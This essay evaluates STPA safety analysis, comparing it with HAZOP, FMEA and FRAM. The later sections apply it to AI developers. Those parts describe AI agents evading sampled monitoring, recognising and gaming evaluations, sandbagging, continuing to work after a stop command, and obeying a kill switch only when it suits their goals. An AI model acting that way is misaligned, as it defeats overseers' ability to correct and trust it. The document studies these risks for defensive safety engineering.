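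A HAZOP team examined a plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because nobody had specified that a gas supply valve must close when one of the reactors shut down. The HAZOP team had not noticed the omission. An STPA team later analysed the same system using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. Its results included the causes of the fire and the changes the company had made afterwards. Leveson reports that both teams had more than ten years' experience with their methods, and that the STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time.

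The STPA team did not know about the fire, so simple hindsight cannot explain its success. But the choice of plant favoured STPA, because the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of this fire. On the most important measure, the STPA team could do better or equally badly, but not worse. A fairer test would use several plants, chosen without regard to what HAZOP had missed. Leveson also does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so we cannot tell whether the crucial one stood out or was one of hundreds.

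### Aviation specialists try the method

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. The organisers did not tell them what had gone wrong with those systems in service until after the analysis.

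The participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked. All said STPA adds something to current practice, and most believed it would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation problems more reliably than current methods.

These are mainly survey answers, and the report doesn't include a count of the hazards each method revealed. The question about the 737 MAX also came after long discussions of what caused its accidents. Thomas helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA, so neither was neutral. They acknowledge that nobody tested STPA on a full certification project.

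Their appendix describes a more impressive case from 2014, when analysts applied STPA to a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had passed its safety assessment and two years of flight tests, and found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators later approved similar systems on other aircraft without an STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines in flight or on the ground, in a way that Thomas and Van Houdt say the 2014 analysis had described. Because the analysis preceded the shutdowns, this is closer to a real prediction than most of the evidence for STPA. But it is one case from a list of 60 mostly favourable ones, and it was Thomas who judged that the events matched the analysis.

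The same appendix summarises a 2017 comparison by MIT and the US Air Force. Separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft, one with STPA and the other with *functional hazard analysis*, a method of working out what would happen if each function of an aircraft went wrong. Functional hazard analysis covered only four of the comparison's nine categories of unsafe coordination between controllers, and in those four it missed 55% of the scenarios that the STPA team identified. This measure uses the STPA team's findings as the standard, so it cannot show what that team missed.

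### What outsiders found

People who helped develop STPA ran most of the early comparisons with older methods. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues make this point in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017) and provide a more independent test. They studied a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA, and Beer then applied FMEA to the same system description without looking at Sulaman's results.

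Their published totals are 13 shared hazards, 9 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. (Most of these "hazards" are wrong or missing signals, which the Handbook would treat as unsafe control actions or their causes.) Their item-by-item list gives a slightly different result, because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries. Counting each hazard once gives 30 in total:

| | Found with STPA | Not found with STPA |
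|---|---|---|
| **Found with FMEA** | 11 | 8 |
| **Not found with FMEA** | 11 | Unknown |

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods give similar results. STPA produced more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. The two analyses took about the same time, although nobody measured the time precisely. Each method had only one analyst, so the differences may reflect the analysts as much as the methods. The system also involved little human input, which may be why neither analyst found any human errors, and which makes the study a poor guide to how STPA would perform on a company, where people are a large part of the system.

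In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman et al. had earlier judged STPA effective because its first step identified 14 inadequate commands or events. That judgment was reasonable, but without a comparison like the one in this study, it could not show that an older method would do about as well.

Other comparisons are more favourable to STPA. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to three systems. The students, who were beginners, found more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA but needed more time for it. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports that STPA with a security extension could take longer than a failure-based method but helped analysts find more hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for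 safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of software.

The comparisons do not justify abandoning older methods. In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method*, two independent teams analysed an autonomous ship with different methods, and the researchers recommended combining the methods. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (2024), flight testers used STPA to identify risks they might otherwise have missed, but had difficulty using it to find specific hardware or software failures. An AI developer could therefore use STPA to examine who is allowed to stop a training run, and FMEA to examine how the power supply or network equipment could fail.

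### Google's five-month pilot

Google tried using STPA to analyze the reliability of its online services, and Falzone and Thomas described the pilot in 2021. Mylius cites the pilot as evidence that STPA is affordable and reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They identified defects and claimed that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If the engineers worked half-time, the pilot took about five person-months, which is little work for that benefit if the claim is right.

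But the claim is about incidents that had already happened. To prevent one of them, the engineers would have had to identify the defect before anyone knew it mattered, persuade their colleagues to fix it, and get a working fix in place in time. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so a team could expect to prevent about two of the four incidents. The real chances are unknown, and they would be lower if the crucial defect was one of hundreds.

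The pilot also had no comparison group. Two good engineers who spent five months reviewing the same services without STPA might have found the same defects. The result is a good reason for another company to try the method, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from STPA.

### NASA as a precedent for analysing an organisation

Most of these comparisons are about machines and their operators. A closer precedent for an AI developer is Leveson and colleagues' 2005 analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority. NASA created this body after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia so that project managers under budget and schedule pressure would no longer have the final say on technical safety requirements.

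Leveson and colleagues used an early form of STPA. They mapped the controllers and their responsibilities, then asked how each controller's decisions could be inadequate and why. They identified about 250 risks and sorted them into those that needed immediate attention, those that mattered in the longer term, and those that NASA could handle through its standard processes. They also built a computer simulation of how the new arrangement might strengthen or decay over time.

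No published follow-up seems to have checked which of the 250 risks materialised. The study shows that analysts can apply the method to a large organisation, but not that the risks they list are the ones that later cause trouble.

### Different analysts, different lists

The results may depend on who does the analysis. The NASA slides *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) describe hazard analysis as "a guided human enumeration", and STPA fits this description. Analysts using STPA look for contexts in which a Start command would be dangerous, but they have to think of those contexts themselves.

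Defenders of STPA can cite later tests by the Spanish aerospace institute INTA and others, which used the Rolls-Royce engine control system to see how consistently trained people apply the method. Thomas and Van Houdt say that participants consistently found the known flaws, but give no figures. Even if participants agreed on a few serious flaws, their lists could otherwise differ widely.

Thomas and Van Houdt add that an STPA team usually needs an experienced facilitator and that success is limited without one. The advice is sensible, but it makes the method hard to test, because defenders can blame any poor result on the team. Leveson says that poorly trained STPA teams have spoiled many published comparisons with HAZOP, and she may be right. Researchers could make the method easier to test by agreeing on what counts as a qualified team before the analysis starts.

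### No way to prove that the list is complete

The Handbook's claim of completeness covers only the four types of unsafe control action. A team can consider all four and still omit a controller from the diagram, or fail to think of the context in which a command is dangerous. Mylius replies that the coverage of an unstructured discussion is even harder to check, since STPA at least leaves a record of which commands the analysts considered and which hazards they linked to each command.

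Two independent analyses can provide a rough estimate of what is missing. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one analysis finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N = a × b / m*

Sulaman and colleagues list 22 hazards found with STPA and 19 found with FMEA, including 11 found with both. The estimated total number of hazards is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they may have missed about 8.

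The estimate of 38 is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that the two analysts find hazards independently. The true total is higher if both tend to notice the obvious hazards, and may be lower if the two methods lead them to look in different places. A company could get a better estimate by having two teams separately apply STPA to the same control structure. The overlap between their findings would also show how much the results depend on the analyst.

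### Ranking findings without likelihoods

Analysts using FMEA can give every failure a *risk priority number*:

*severity × probability of occurrence × difficulty of detection*

Sulaman and colleagues' version multiplies three factors, each rated from 1 to 5. A failure to switch back to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker pretending to be one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because Beer rated the attack as very unlikely. STPA has no step that produces such a score.

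The lack of a score matters less if the available scores are poor. Sulaman and colleagues say that the risk priority number can be misleading. Their example is the attack, which could cause a crash but ranks far below the braking fault. A misleading score could be worse than none if it moved a serious hazard to the bottom of the list.

Managers still need to decide what to work on first. Mylius suggests choosing the most important losses first and examining only the unsafe control actions that could lead to them. This shortens the analysis but does not rank the remaining findings. A company can sort those by severity and by the cost of the remedy. Naming the person who may stop a weekend training run costs almost nothing, so the company can do it without estimating how often it will need that person. The decision is harder for expensive remedies, such as rebuilding the network that separates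 the test machines from the internet.

### How much work it takes

The three scopes of Rismani and colleagues' text-to-image case took 10 to 12 hours each and together produced 47 unsafe control actions, or roughly one every 40 to 45 minutes. If each loop took as long as one of those scopes, the invented developer could analyse its data, training, release and monitoring loops in 40 to 48 hours. A real company would need longer, because its diagrams would be larger and the analysts would have to interview staff.

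The volume of results can also be a burden. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes an analysis of a language system at the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation. The system reads managers' weekly reports and flags problems that may affect several customers. The analysis covered the system's training and tuning as well as its use. Crombie and Byrne used 13 control structures to derive 69 loss scenarios linked to unsafe control actions, 86 other loss scenarios, and more than 100 remedies.

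Some of the findings would not come from testing the model. One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports, in which case even a perfect model would miss it. But many of the remedies are ordinary good practice, such as peer review and access controls, which a company might adopt without STPA.

Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive and poorly suited to rapid software development, where few people have safety training. This is a serious objection at an AI company. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If the analysis had to start again for every model, one that took as long as Google's pilot would be out of date before it was finished.

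Mylius replies that much of the analysis would not have to be redone for a new model. The model may have the same release board, duty officer and monitoring team as the last one, so analysts can reuse most of the control structure and look at what has changed. How much they can reuse depends on how stable the organisation is, and OpenAI changed its rules for alerts, network access and internal use within a few months in 2026. Mylius also argues that a company can begin with a single threat, and that fixing a defect late usually costs more than fixing it early.

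Mylius expects someone who already works in system safety to learn enough STPA for a pilot within a few weeks, while Thomas and Van Houdt say a facilitator typically needs years of experience on large projects. Both could be right, since a company could train its own analysts and hire a facilitator. Leveson reports that STPA has cost less than other standard methods in several industries, particularly once people have experience with it, but she gives no figures.

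### Language models as assistants

Language models can list hazards quickly and cheaply. In their analysis of the hiking app, Hong and colleagues identified 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to generate 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. With human supervision, the model merged these into 50.

The price does not include the time people spend checking the output. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 1,159 hazards, the review would take almost 39 hours, as long as some of the manual analyses described above. Merging the hazards first saves most of this time, but a reviewer who sees only the merged list may not notice if an important hazard was lost in the merge. The model also generated 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard, and Hong and colleagues explored only three of the hazards further.

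The 50 hazards vary in quality. Some are useful, such as the app recommending trails during dangerous conditions. But one listed hazard is that the app lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance. By the Handbook's definition this is a missing control, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard has chosen a solution before identifying the problem.

Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure the model's accuracy. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used a model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and checked them, but did not compare them with what experts would have written unaided. Neither group established how many real hazards a model misses. Researchers could measure this by giving the same system description to a model and to several expert teams, then counting the valid hazards that only the experts found, those that only the model found, and the model's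 mistakes.

Mylius expects STPA's small, well-defined steps to suit language models better than an open-ended request to find risks, and notes that other systematic methods have the same advantage. He also cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that people should treat using language models to write safety arguments as experimental until further research establishes its validity. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so their suggestions have probably improved. More capable models also create a new problem for an AI developer. If a model helps list the ways its successor could escape oversight, the analysts need some assurance that it has not left any out on purpose.

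### Whether AI developers use STPA

No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it uses STPA on its own pipeline. Google's pilot concerned the reliability of online services. The Aerospace Corporation analysed how it trained a language system, but it does not develop advanced general-purpose models. The published analyses closest to the subject come from researchers who worked from public documents or hypothetical cases.

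A company could be using the method privately. Thomas and Van Houdt note that aircraft manufacturers do not have to tell regulators when they use STPA, and that they have little reason to volunteer newly discovered hazards while regulators have no policy on such findings. AI companies may have the same incentive to keep quiet. Mylius recommends that they name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks, which would show whether they use STPA but would not reveal any weaknesses.

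He also proposes that a company compare the results of a pilot with the hazards it already knows about and record how much time the pilot took. The comparison would be more informative if a second team spent the same number of hours using the company's current methods. Before a new training run begins, both teams could give their lists to someone outside the project. After a year, that person could check which list included more of the problems that occurred and how many entries had wasted the company's time.

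## What an analysis of the control structure leaves out

A control structure describes who directs what when analysts draw it, but the company keeps changing afterwards. The diagram also shows the model as one more box, although the model can affect the information people use to judge it and may make decisions by rules that nobody can read. These problems limit what STPA can find, even when a good team does the analysis.

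### Controls that weaken without an unsafe decision

Analysts use STPA to find unsafe decisions, but hazards can also arise from ordinary variation in work when nothing has failed. The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is designed to find these. The analyst describes the system as a set of activities, or *functions*. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs before it can start, the resources it uses, the controls that regulate it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one becomes an input, precondition, resource, control, or time limit of the other. The analyst then asks what happens if several coupled functions vary at once, each within acceptable limits.

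Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the internal coding agent they had also analysed with STPA. Four of their functions are everyday work: a developer gives the agent tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether the code enters the shared codebase, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. Two background functions provide computing infrastructure and set policies. They identified four patterns that could make this arrangement less safe.

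In *correlated drift*, the same pressures loosen several controls together. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each choice is reasonable by itself. Suppose a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, and each check misses 10% of such changes, so that all three miss one in 1,000. If each check drifts to missing 20%, all three miss eight in 1,000, although no single check looks much worse.

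A *change of model* immediately creates a similar gap if the old monitoring settings stay in place, for example when staff get access to a new model before testing is finished.

*Codebase saturation* is slower. The agent reads the existing code before each task and then adds to it, so the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgements. If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, the omission starts to look normal, and the tests the agent has written won't detect it.

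In the last pattern, *rationale-anchored review*, the reviewer is guided by the explanation that the agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads that the agent "removed a redundant check" tends to confirm that the check was removed, without asking whether it was redundant. More review time would not solve this, because a careful reviewer has read the same explanation.

All four patterns are plausible, but nobody has shown that they occur at an AI company. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how companies intend the work to go. They used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, and discarded two that they had developed. One of these, in which data leaks out through side effects of the agent's work, was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best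 under imperfect conditions, so an agent that deliberately evades its monitors is outside its normal scope.

STPA can cover part of this. A permission that stays in force after the task ends is a control action that lasts too long, so an analyst could list it as a UCA. The combined effect of fifty exceptions, three deleted monitoring rules and a growing backlog of reviews is harder to see, because these belong to different control loops. As with the list of approved commands, somebody has to be responsible for the total. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, note that controls often decay because a long period without accidents makes an organisation complacent. They recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes.

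Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an auditor could measure the number and age of permission exceptions, the share of activity that the monitors cover, and the volume of agent-written code relative to the reviewers' capacity. These measures would not detect anchoring. To test for it, a company could plant faulty changes with convincing explanations and see whether reviewers catch more of them when they read the code before the explanation.

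### Feedback that depends on the model

Codebase saturation is one way a model can influence its own assessment. Carlucci and colleagues' hazard H-7 covers the general problem. Their constraint requires a company to establish and maintain its evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system under evaluation. If the model has influenced any of these, the company must set the affected material aside until it has a replacement from an independent source.

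Current practice makes this difficult. Carlucci and colleagues' generic developer uses AI systems as monitors and code reviewers, lets its agents read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and asks the deployed model to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. This is useful because a capable model may find flaws that people would miss, but the company then has to rely on the model to report every weakness it finds.

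Checks can fail even if the model is not deceptive. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer or monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. In the earlier example, suppose the three checks are an AI reviewer, an AI monitor and a human reviewer. If a flaw falls in a blind spot the AI systems share, both AI checks miss it and only the human can catch it. The chance that all three checks miss the flaw is then one in ten instead of one in 1,000, and adding another monitor with the same blind spot would not help.

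An analyst can use the control diagram to mark every feedback arrow that passes through the model or a closely related one, and then require at least one other feedback channel for each serious hazard. At the hypothetical developer, that channel could be a network traffic log kept on machines the agent cannot reach, tests that people wrote and keep outside the shared codebase, or a random sample of sessions that no program has filtered.

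The diagram does not show how independent two channels are. Even a monitor from another company may have learned from much the same text as the agent and may overlook the same flaws. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give both models the same faulty code and compare their mistakes.

### Capability tests that models recognise

A developer can set a constraint before training that ties safeguards to capability, but somebody must eventually measure the capability. The measurement may be wrong if the model can detect that it is being tested.

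Recent models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of conversations and asked which came from tests. All 12 did well above chance, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level in a few months.

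A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. But awareness did not seem to change the outcome systematically, and one model suspected a simulation and carried out the hazardous step anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped its latest model's choices but hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

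The direction of the error in a test result matters to an analyst. If a model deliberately does badly, it looks less capable than it is, and its safeguards may then be too weak. Behaving well only during tests makes a model look more trustworthy than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model can also look less trustworthy than it is, if it behaves badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

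Tests also have more ordinary weaknesses. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

One response is to add a safety margin, *m*, for what the tests missed. The earlier constraint *c* ≤ *g*, which keeps measured capability within what the safeguards can handle, becomes *c + m* ≤ *g*. But nobody knows how large *m* should be, and a model that hides its abilities well could exceed any margin the developer chose.

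A better response is to rely less on the measurement. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that capability-based methods are not yet mature enough for systematic governance. It recommends controlling where a company uses an AI system, what the system's tools let it do, and what it may do without approval. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot misdirect a payment through it, regardless of the agent's score on a fraud test.

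This argument is close to the case for STPA and has the same weakness, since a sufficiently capable agent might obtain the access that the company withheld. Apollo Research also expects economic and strategic pressure to push companies to let their systems do more, which would be correlated drift on a larger scale. It therefore still calls for rigorous testing before deployment and for research on alignment, or making a system's goals match what people intend.

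### When the model is the controller

STPA explains a controller's decisions by its process model and decision rule. An engineer can read Autobrake's program, and an investigator can ask a duty officer why a run continued. Neither approach works well for a neural network that blocks answers or runs commands, because its decision rule is spread across billions of numbers and any explanation it gives may be inaccurate.

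Carlucci and colleagues' STPA treats the coding agent as a controller, and one of the unsafe control actions it lists is writing code after the engineer has told the agent to stop. They list as a possible cause that training has taught the agent to prioritize finishing the task over obeying a stop signal. This warning is useful, but an analyst could write it about any agent. It does not show whether a particular agent has learned this priority or when it would act on it.

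The best defence comes from Barrett and colleagues, who argue that STPA has always dealt with controllers whose reasoning is hidden. People are also "somewhat inscrutable black boxes" and can deceive their supervisors. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. Another difference is that analysts can draw on decades of research into how pilots and operators make mistakes, whereas what they learn about one AI model may not apply to its successor.

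Barrett and colleagues' framework covers a human controller who directs a process containing an AI system, and leaves the hardest case, AI controllers, for future work. They asked which features of AI could make each part of the control loop inadequate, and compiled a table of causal factors that analysts can use as prompts when writing loss scenarios. Each row links a hazard and a control action to a cause and an underlying feature of AI. In one row, the control action is a kill switch, and the AI system has goals of its own and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. Other rows concern organisations that depend too heavily on an AI system to correct it, and regulation that lags behind the technology. They also suggest reading the table backwards, from cause to effect, to see what a change to one feature might prevent.

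They tried the table on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. Staff check a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent predicts which conversations staff will sample and follows its instructions only in those, so the staff conclude that it is working well and miss a real plot. In another, the agent finds better signs of a plot than the search terms it was given and starts to ignore the terms. The staff notice and force it to use the terms again, which makes the system less safe.

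The second scenario is more interesting because the correction is a mistake even though the feedback is accurate. But the agency is hypothetical, and the same people wrote the table and did the analysis. The exercise shows that the table can prompt ideas, but not that another analyst would find more with it than without it.

Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to address alignment or whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems. They suggest that if analysts cannot design an effective control structure for a proposed system, this could persuade its designers not to build it. But a complete control structure would not be a sufficient reason to go ahead, because the model inside it might still have goals that nobody intended.

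### Extending STPA to a trained network

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, take the opposite approach and analyse the learned behaviour itself. Their method is for systems trained by reinforcement learning, and it needs a trained agent to work on:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the agent's mission into phases, which take the place of the control structure.
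3. Test the agent separately on each phase.
4. List the UCAs for each phase.
5. Disturb the agent with wind, faulty sensors or delays to find out when and why the UCAs occur.
6. Set limits on where people may use the agent, change its training to correct the weaknesses, and repeat the analysis.

The test case is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone has to get past a tree:

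| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone succeeded 90% of the time with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Most failures happened because it avoided the obstacle too weakly, although in wind it sometimes also overcorrected.

The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. One hazard they identified is the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, and this happened even with a single tree and no wind. They counted these flights as successes because the drone did not crash. The tests were also small. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 flights without a failure about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

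They then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but do not report whether the drone improved. They also did not test whether their method works better than a standard evaluation. They acknowledge that it may miss some loss scenarios and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulation does not reproduce. A language model would be harder to analyse this way, because its work does not divide into three predictable phases.

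### Complement or substitute

Carlucci and colleagues see their methods as a complement to the study of models. A bolder position is that, before training, analysis of the control structure can replace the study of models.

The drone is a good test of the two positions. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed its trouble in wind to training that had included too little of it. An analyst could have found this gap before training, without a test flight, by comparing the simulated weather with the weather in which the drone was meant to fly. Correcting it then would also have taken less work. But the analyst would have needed test flights to learn that the drone failed almost half the time in a wind of 9 metres per second, or that it flew too close to a tree in still air.

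The bolder position is therefore right about some decisions. A company can name the person who can stop a run, record where its documents came from and compare images with lists of known illegal material without studying the network, because the right decision is the same for almost any network. It needs to study the network to decide whether a barrier will hold, whether a monitor shares the agent's blind spots or whether a model is fit for release.

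Even before training, developers can add evidence about capability to the analysis of the control structure by studying the previous model and smaller trial runs. Once training starts, they can also test unfinished versions of the new model. This evidence is imperfect, since the new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, but using it is better than leaving capability out of the analysis. The STPA team can then specify which tests the developer must run at each stage, who receives the results, and what the new model may not do before then.
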